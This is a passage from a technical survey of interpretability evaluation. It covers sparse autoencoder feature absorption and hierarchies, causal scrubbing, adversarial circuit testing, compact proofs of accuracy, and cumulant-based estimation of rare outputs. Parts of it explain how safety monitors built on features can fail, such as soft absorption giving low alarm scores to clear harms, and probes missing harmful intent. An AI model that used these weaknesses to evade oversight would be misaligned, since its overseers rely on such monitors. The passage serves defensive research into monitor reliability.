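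Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy, where the nested SAE kept the general features active and an ordinary SAE did not. They then looked for absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the nested SAE had less absorption than ordinary ones and was better at detecting and removing concepts, but its reconstructions were slightly worse.

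*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in nested SAE training guarantees that the most useful features will recur in another run. Zhao and colleagues add that an error in an early feature affects every larger part of the dictionary, because those parts all include that feature.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general feature is active and adds at most one refinement. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

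A specific feature in this hierarchical SAE can't fire without its general feature, so absorption in the original sense is impossible. But if the general feature fails to fire, none of its specific features can fire either, and if a token combines two specific features under the same general one, only one of them can fire. On Gemma 2-2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard one and found some sensible groups, such as divorce and engagement under marriage.

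### Six kinds of SAE compared

Those examples come from each method's developers, who used different tests. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE on the activations of three image models. The hierarchical SAE has a built-in structure. For the others, they made feature A the parent of feature B if A was nearly always active when B was. They used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and another 500,000 to test it. The table shows the results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

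| Kind of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeps the k strongest features | 2,120 | 80 |
| Separate groups of features | 974 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries, as in Bussmann and colleagues | 1,012 | 2 |
| Nested limits on the number of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy, as in Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, fits what earlier features left over | 0 | 0 |

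Only the SAE with nested limits on the number of active features produced a hierarchy with many features below the second level. Its specific features were also more consistently active alongside their general ones. The SAE with nested dictionaries learned mostly abstract features, with no clear progression from general to specific. In the SAE with a built-in hierarchy, the refinements were often more abstract than the features they were meant to refine, or had no clear meaning. Muchane and colleagues found sensible groups in text, but these results show that forcing features into a hierarchy doesn't ensure that the hierarchy makes sense.

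Grandien and colleagues also identified a milder form of absorption, called soft absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A monitor that raises an alarm when a general feature exceeds a threshold could therefore give the lowest scores to the clearest examples of a specific harm. Nested training reduced ordinary absorption but didn't remove the soft form.

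Some groups reflected how the image model had learned. CLIP's features for swimming pools and billiard tables fell under one general feature, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for both. The comparison covers only images, and it measures a feature's specificity by how similar the images that activate it are, without human judgments. The hierarchies also depend on how the researchers built them, although changing the threshold left the ranking of the methods much the same.

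### Holes in visual concepts

Image models divide a picture into small squares called patches, and a standard SAE describes each patch separately. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the SAE's loss. The loss therefore doesn't reward using one feature for a whole lawn, and the SAE may use several features that each cover scattered pieces of it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) proposes this as one cause of the holes that researchers often find in visual features.

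Spatial-SAE describes each patch in two steps. It first predicts the patch from its neighbours alone, then uses a second set of features for whatever this prediction misses. A penalty encourages neighbouring patches to have similar first descriptions and different second ones.

On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE identified the concepts better than a standard SAE in 96% of comparisons. On real images, Mencattini and colleagues took the best single feature for each labelled class, such as grass or ceiling, and compared its F1 score with that of a linear probe trained on labelled examples. For SAEs that keep the k strongest features, the average rose from 57.5% of the probe's score with the standard version to 65.4% with the spatial version. Single features had fewer holes but still did much worse than the probe.

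The improvement came with a loss of fine detail. Spatial-SAE explained 0.11 less of the variance than a standard SAE for patterns that change gradually across an image, and 0.37 less for patterns that change sharply between patches. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts rarely appear in the sharply changing patterns. This is plausible for lawns and ceilings, but less so for an object that covers a single patch, because representing it would depend almost entirely on those patterns.

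### Hand-made groups in attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* groups features by hand. The researchers used a relative of the SAE to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes a single prompt as an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature and each link shows how strongly one feature affects another. A graph can contain too many features to read, so they merged features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes".

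For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode combines several features related to Texas and leads to another group that promotes the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas group plays the role they assigned to it.

A supernode shows only the combined effect of its features. If one feature raises the score of an answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3, their sum is 0, and the link between the group and the answer disappears. As with total cholesterol, changing the group can have opposite effects depending on which feature changes. The Texas experiment changed all the features together, so it didn't test for this. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so a group that works for Dallas may need different features for Houston.

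### The part that SAEs don't reconstruct

All of these groups leave out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Attribution graphs represent it as separate error nodes, which have effects but no interpretation. The GPT-4 test in the first section showed how much worse a model's predictions can get without it.

SAE reconstruction error is partly systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues used a linear function of the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. The contexts that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for smaller ones. Training a larger SAE may therefore reduce the average error while the same texts remain the hardest to reconstruct.

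The part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict seemed different in kind from the rest. It contained fewer features that a larger SAE might still learn, and new SAEs trained on it did worse, so it is hard to express as features. It still accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the language model's predictions.

### Detecting harmful requests with SAE features

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data. A classifier that used the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

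A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed vectors also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Absorption can't explain this result, because the probe can use the combined contributions of all the features. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Other evaluations support the same conclusion. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers based on SAE features did no better than those based on the original activations. In another, with 500 concepts, four simple methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. A reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the activation it came from, so an SAE is at a disadvantage in this kind of task.

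Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong thing, because in each case the researcher already knew the concept and could train a probe or ask a language model. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, such as an unexpected property of headlines that predicts how many readers click on them. This use is important for safety research because harmful behaviour isn't always known in advance. A researcher could use an SAE to discover a concept and then train a probe to detect it. But an SAE can reveal only concepts for which it has a feature, so finding nothing suspicious in its dictionary is weak evidence that the model represents nothing suspicious.

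### Descriptions in words

The last step is usually to give each feature or group a short description, such as "citations in scientific papers". This is the coarsest summary, because a single phrase replaces the feature's values on all tokens. Language models write most of these descriptions, since large SAEs have too many features for people to label. As Peng and colleagues explain, a common method is to show a language model some texts where the feature is strong and others where it is weak, and ask what the first set has in common. To score the description, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the concept, and the researcher measures how well these marks agree with the feature's values.

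A feature's description can score highly even if the feature consistently misses some of the cases described. Suppose a feature has the description "words that start with S" but never fires on "short", which makes up 2% of the S-words in the sample. A test with 50 S-words and 50 other words would include "short" about once. If the feature were otherwise perfect, the description would agree with it on about 99 of the 100 words, and the one disagreement would look like noise. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples are even less likely to reveal the exception, because those examples can't include a word on which the feature doesn't fire.

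Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the broader concepts that made up a feature, and asked it to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options described random features, so the model may only have had to distinguish unrelated topics, such as Einstein and rugby. The test shows that the broader descriptions are informative, but a harder version would use closely related features as the wrong options.

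Also, only some of a model's activity corresponds to words. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described the J-space, the word-related part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, which held at most a tenth of the variance. The model could still write fluently without it, so much of the processing behind fluent writing must happen elsewhere. People can label features outside the J-space by looking at examples, but the right description may not be a concept that the model could name.

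## Testing a simplified explanation on average and in the worst case

To explain how a network produces a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they believe is enough to produce that behaviour. A circuit is a summary because it leaves out most of the network. Researchers test it by disabling everything outside it and comparing the output with that of the full network. The result depends on how they disable the rest and on whether they report the average difference or the largest.

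### Disabling everything outside the circuit

In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and the feedforward networks between attention steps. Each component adds its output to a shared vector that every later component receives. A circuit can therefore include a component's connection to one later component and exclude its connections to others. To disable, or ablate, a connection, researchers subtract the earlier component's output from the later component's input and add a replacement. Common replacements are zero, the earlier component's mean output over a dataset, and its output on another, randomly chosen input (resampling ablation).

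Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer computes only the absolute value, which is always 1. The component then passes on no information about the input. Replacing its output with zero, or with its mean, which is also zero, changes the next layer's result from 1 to 0 and makes the component look important. Resampling replaces the output with the component's output on a randomly chosen input, which is always +1 or −1, so the result stays at 1. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends resampling because it removes the link between a component's output and the current input but keeps the output among the values the component normally produces.

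Researchers can also run the test in reverse by removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ran both tests on channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern across an image. Removing a small share of the channels in an image classifier greatly reduced its accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify black widows but no other class. Accuracy on a class is an average over images, so these tests can miss unusual pictures of a spider that the network recognises in another way.

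### Errors that cancel

Suppose a circuit's score for the right answer is 2 higher than the full network's on half of a dataset and 2 lower on the other half. Their average scores are equal, although the circuit's score is off by 2 on every input. Averaging the absolute errors reveals the problem, but it still hides rare failures. The table compares this circuit with another whose errors also average to zero.

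| Errors on 100 inputs | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Largest absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on 50 inputs, −2 on 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 on 99 inputs, +99 on one | 0 | 1.98 | 99 |

Cancellation also occurs inside a network. Melander and colleagues found that in the early layers of an image classifier, channels with large positive effects on the output at some positions in the image tended to have similarly large negative effects at others. The net effect of such a channel can be close to zero even though its effects at individual positions are large.

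### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test because it also checks claims about what each part of a circuit computes. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches its steps to components of the network. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing and circuit analysis as forms of causal abstraction.

In an example from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and must compute whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C plays no part. If so, a researcher should be able to replace A's output on (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's output can come from any input.

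The algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a random input that agrees with the current one on the variable that component is supposed to represent, then does the same for the components that feed into it. It takes the activations of all other components from unrelated inputs. A single run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well on average as it did before the replacements.

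Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They scored it on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The score was 88% when the hypothesis included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details for the third head, and 72% when it included both.

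They also tested the standard account of induction heads, the attention heads that copy from earlier text. In a two-layer language model, the simple version recovered only 35% of performance. Comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one, and allowing information to take several more routes, raised this to 86%. The low score is evidence that the familiar explanation was incomplete. The higher score is harder to interpret, because the missing 14% could be a small error on every text or a large error on a few.

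### False explanations that pass

The 2023 post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that a false hypothesis can pass if the replacements improve the network's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others. This happens mainly when the network already makes mistakes.

Suppose each input contains two independent coin tosses. The task is to report the first toss, but the network reports the second, so it is right half the time. A researcher proposes that the second toss has no effect on the output. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each input's second toss with the second toss from another input chosen at random. The network is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers all of its performance. But the replacement changes the answer on half of the inputs: a quarter of all inputs go from right to wrong, and a quarter go from wrong to right.

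Commenters on the post suggested averaging the absolute change in loss on each input, which would expose the error in the coin example. They also suggested choosing the permitted replacement that does the most damage. One objection to comparing losses input by input is that it penalises an explanation for leaving out random interference in the network's output, which is unrelated to why the network performs well on average. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain average accuracy, but less persuasive if the aim is to find out when the network will do something harmful, since a rare harmful answer can look like interference until someone investigates it.

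Redwood Research describes a related failure involving mechanisms that counteract each other. Suppose that, on ordinary inputs, a rule of thumb adds 3 to the score of the right answer, another mechanism adds 1, and an inhibitor subtracts 1. The inhibitor helps only when the rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. A circuit with just the rule of thumb gives the right answer a score of 3, the same as the full network, so it looks complete even though it omits the inhibitor, which prevents mistakes on unusual inputs.

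The dataset also limits the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't determine which one a component detects. It can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same results on that data either. The 2023 post describes a network that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y for positive numbers. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y passes perfectly, although the network takes reciprocals first. The two calculations agree on positive numbers but differ for x = 1 and y = −1.

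Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), asking AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This shows that access to a model's internal activity doesn't always improve predictions, though the study didn't test circuits directly.

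### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, like the example with Juana and Kristi.
- **Docstring.** A four-layer model with attention heads but no feedforward networks reads a Python function and a partial description of its parameters, and predicts the name of the next parameter to describe.
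- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. Mapping entropy is also based on this divergence. If the model is certain of one token and the circuit gives that token a probability of q, the divergence is −log q. A divergence of 0.6 then means that q is about 55%, and a divergence of 7 means that q is about 1 in 1,100.

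Resampling takes its replacement activations from a second input. In the main test, the researchers allowed this to be any input from the same task. In a supplementary test, they matched the two inputs closely, as the original studies had done. For IOI, the matched sentences had the same place and object but different names. The table shows the results of the supplementary test for a million random pairs per task.

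| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

The largest divergence was 15 times the mean for IOI and about 7 times the mean for the other two. These ratios can mislead, because the greater-than circuit's worst case was only about as bad as the IOI circuit's average case. In the ten worst greater-than cases, the circuit's most likely answers were all valid numbers. In one of the worst IOI cases, the prompt describes Jacob giving a necklace to someone after he and Stephen have fun at a house. GPT-2 answers "Stephen", but the circuit confidently answers "Jacob".

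These circuits failed on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain, whereas the simplified models that Friedman and colleagues studied failed on unfamiliar brackets. The failures were partly systematic. The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. This is only a hypothesis, because some of the worst sentences were about basketballs and the dataset had only eight objects.

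### Does the replacement input matter?

For the main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacements. The mean divergence was much higher than with matched pairs, at 5.15 for IOI, 3.91 for docstring and 2.09 for greater-than, and the largest values were 14.64, 12.07 and 5.31. The published explanation of IOI depends only on the names, so changing the place and object in the replacement shouldn't matter. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though that word wasn't in the input.

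The divergences listed for these mixed pairs may be unreliable. One of the ten worst IOI cases has a divergence of 13.35, even though "Erica" is the most likely answer for both the circuit and GPT-2. Since GPT-2 strongly favoured "Erica", a divergence that large would normally require the circuit to give it a probability of about 1 in 600,000. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's most likely token must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. The cases listed for matched pairs don't show this inconsistency, so they are better evidence.

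The largest values come from random samples, so even worse inputs may exist, but sampling can put an upper bound on the error for most inputs. The paper proves that with 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, takes about 31,000 pairs. Neither bound covers the remaining inputs, and both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

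### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A guarantee that covers every input requires a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each model has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward network. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

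In these models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. If the largest number is 1 above three other numbers that are all equal, it gets about 53% of the attention. If it is 5 above them, it gets over 99%.

The most direct proof runs a model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on a sequence such as (10, 25, 50, 30) if it is right on certain simpler sequences, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (25, 25, 50, 30), which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value. The number of cases then scales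 with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and hardly depends on the length of the sequence.

Even shorter proofs use the explanation of attention. Numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, so the proof can group them and assume that each has the most harmful effect any of them could have. If another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as an error without checking it. Gross and colleagues call this approach pessimal ablation. Mean and resampling ablation replace the unexplained parts of a model with typical values, but a proof must use their worst possible values. The simplification can then err in only one direction, as with Elboher and colleagues' rule for merging neurons.

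| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers far below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use the roughest approximation of two parts of the model | 2 million | 28.3% |

The models' true accuracy is the same in every row, so the loss comes entirely from the proofs. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate simplification tended to give tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading an explanation by the length and tightness of the proof based on it. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof must either check more cases or give a weaker bound.

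### Why small errors ruin the bound

A proof that bounds each part separately can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a variable y, which is either 1 or 2. If y = 1, the parts are 10 and 0, and if y = 2, they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0 + 0 = 0.

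Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimum. In the example, the second part averages 0 at y = 1 and 10 at y = 2. Moving these averages to the first part makes that part 10 in both cases and leaves 0 in the second, so the proof guarantees the full 10. Without this step, the proved accuracy in the third row of the table would have been 34.9%.

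This trick depends on knowing how the two parts vary together, and often nobody knows. The table of attention scores between numbers is the product of several matrices, and one direction in it is about 600 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that direction after multiplying the matrices causes little error. But if a researcher simplifies each matrix before multiplying, the proof has to cover every way the small errors might combine. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proved accuracy is trivial.

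A similar problem arose with the part of the model that bypasses attention and barely affects the model's answers. A standard approximation of this part, with a crude bound on the remaining error, reduced the provable accuracy to about 0.0003%. A tighter bound on the same error raised it to 63.3%.

Larger networks make this harder. If 100 components each contribute an independent error of +0.1 or −0.1, the total is typically about 1, because most of the errors cancel. A proof that doesn't assume independence must allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost certainly still choose it, but the proof fails. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer could double an error, a proof would have to allow for an initial error of 0.001 growing to about a million after 30 layers.

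Cancellation made a false explanation look correct in the coin example. Here the explanation is true, but its bound is useless because the proof can't rely on errors cancelling. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up in a network. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

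### Average accuracy and individual inputs

A proved lower bound on average accuracy does not guarantee a correct answer on every input. With 16.8 million possible sequences, a proved accuracy of 95.3% allows for up to about 790,000 errors. An attacker who could find those sequences and sent nothing else would reduce the model's accuracy to zero. Random testing would also estimate the average with much less computation. With 10,000 random sequences, a standard statistical bound gives the accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

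Unlike a random test, the proofs identify particular sequences on which the model is certain to be right, because they divide the possible inputs into groups and check each group separately. An attacker restricted to those sequences can't cause an error. The proofs don't establish whether the model is right on the remaining sequences. Gross and colleagues point out that the results for separate groups can be combined into a bound for any distribution of valid inputs, but this bound is useful only if most of those inputs fall in groups that the proof covers.

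### How far the proofs have scaled

The method scales well to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues proved average accuracies of 94.1% for models that find the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, each in under two minutes. Running a model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

These models have only one layer, and their task is to find the largest number. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the proofs to one-layer models with a feedforward network, trained on modular addition. They leave open whether the approach can work for larger models, because it requires an accurate explanation of the model.

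In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare compact proofs with clustering, SAEs and circuit analysis, and consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations. They describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid but contradictory explanations. Researchers could use compact proofs to help choose between such explanations, by comparing how much accuracy each one lets them prove with the same amount of computation. This comparison is possible even when neither bound is tight enough to certify the model as safe.

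## Estimating rare behaviour from summary statistics

Researchers can't yet prove that a large model behaves well on every input, and random tests seldom include very rare inputs. A third option is to describe how a layer's activations are distributed and use that description to estimate how often a rare output should occur. The estimate comes with no guarantee, but it could cover behaviour that nobody has seen the model produce.

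### What moments reveal about a rare unit

The kth moment of an activation X is the average of Xᵏ over inputs. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.

The unit that outputs 50 on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.158. In a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, 50 is about 316 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of a value at least that high is about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁰⁰. A researcher who summarised the unit with this Gaussian would conclude that it never reaches 50.

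The mistake shows up in the fourth moment. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any Gaussian and about 100,000 for this unit. If the unit also had Gaussian variation with a variance of 1, its kurtosis would still be about 62. But if the rare value were then 5 instead of 50, the kurtosis would be 3.006, so the fourth moment reveals rare events only if they are large compared with the unit's other variation.

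An exact fourth moment can also limit how often large values occur. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs where |X| is at least t is at most the average of X⁴ divided by t⁴. For the unit with added variation, this means |X| is 50 or more on at most about 1.05 inputs in 100,000. The same calculation with the second moment gives a limit of 41 in 100,000.

Estimating the fourth moment from a sample doesn't help, because most samples of 10,000 inputs don't include the rare one, and in those samples the unit with added variation has a kurtosis of about 3. A sample's kurtosis also can't exceed its size, so 10,000 inputs can never give the true value of 100,000. To use the fourth moment, a researcher would have to calculate it from the network's weights.

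### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to make such calculations possible. The calculations rely on the principle that two expressions should be presumed independent unless there is an argument to the contrary, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) summarises it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to make this principle precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

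*Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center's review of its work in 2025, describes a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million.

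If the three conditions always occur together, however, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A proof that uses only the separate probabilities can't rule out this case, so it can't guarantee that the probability is below 10⁻⁶. The presumption of independence gives a much lower estimate, which a researcher has to revise if they learn that the conditions are connected. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general procedure can allow the sensible uses of this presumption while excluding spurious ones.

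### Propagating cumulants through a network

Cumulants are combinations of moments that make the presumption easy to apply. The first cumulant of X, written κ(X), is its mean, and κ(X, X) is its variance. For two variables, κ(X, Y) is the covariance, defined by

average of XY = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

Higher cumulants measure dependence among three or more variables, which can include the same variable repeated. A cumulant is zero if its variables split into two independent groups, so presuming independence means setting unknown cumulants of this kind to zero. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

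Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates those of each layer from those of the layer before. Consider a network with two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂.

1. The sums inside the two ReLUs each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from the weights.
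2. A known formula for the ReLU of a Gaussian gives h₁ and h₂ a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68.
3. Adding them gives the output a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 1.36.

These figures are correct and can be calculated without running the network, but they are not enough to estimate how often rare outputs occur. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 8 about once in 500 million inputs, while the true output exceeds 8 about once in 32,000. When both ReLUs are active, the output is 2x₁, so it exceeds 8 whenever x₁ exceeds 4. The higher cumulants contain the missing information about the long upper tail.

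A wide network has too many cumulants to track them all, since even a layer of 256 neurons has millions of third-order ones. After each layer, the algorithm therefore keeps the cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops most of the higher-order ones, which is a form of coarse-graining. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this procedure as alternating between an exact step of the computation and a simplification that stops the description from growing exponentially.

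### Results for random networks

Since 2025, the organisation has aimed to match random sampling. Averaging N random outputs gives a mean squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. Its researchers conjecture that every network has a short explanation that would let an algorithm do at least as well in the same time without relying on samples. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable, because it is meant to help an algorithm, not a person. Most interpretability researchers want an account that people can understand.

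In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show that cumulant propagation can estimate the expected output of some networks with less computation than sampling. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, and assume random weights and Gaussian inputs. For a fixed depth, width n and a sufficiently small target error, they prove that cumulant propagation needs 1/n of the computation that sampling needs, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments use ReLU.

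In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

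The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 random samples take. With this much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30%. It remained more accurate than every alternative they tested down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

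### Why training breaks the method

The method works in wide random networks because each neuron's input is the sum of many weakly related contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can matter much more in a trained network.

In the extreme case of the rare unit, the first five cumulants are about 0.0005, 0.025, 1.25, 62.5 and 3,125. Each later one is about 50 times the one before, so wherever the algorithm stops, it drops cumulants larger than any it has kept.

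One proposed solution is to give the algorithm advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and to update this advice at every training step. In 2025 the researchers reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the weights after that layer are trained.

If the method can be extended, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a dangerous output. Ordinary training can't respond to an event that never occurs in the training data, but an estimate calculated from the weights might still include it. So far, Wu and colleagues have demonstrated such training only in a very small case, where a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16. The method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

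### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton, also at the Alignment Research Center, tested several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random input. They used eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text, but drew each token independently, so the texts were mostly nonsense.

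They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for the target to appear by chance in most cases.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more likely and then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each sampled input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, if a tenth of the sampled inputs produce the target and each of those was 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

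- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score. It makes helpful tokens more likely, draws new inputs, updates the estimates and repeats. It still chooses each token independently.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** changes one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs. It uses gradients to propose replacements, and accepts or rejects them so that the walk spends more time on inputs with a high score for the target. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

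The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and doesn't need an input that produces the target.

- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It treats this gap as roughly Gaussian and estimates how often it would close.
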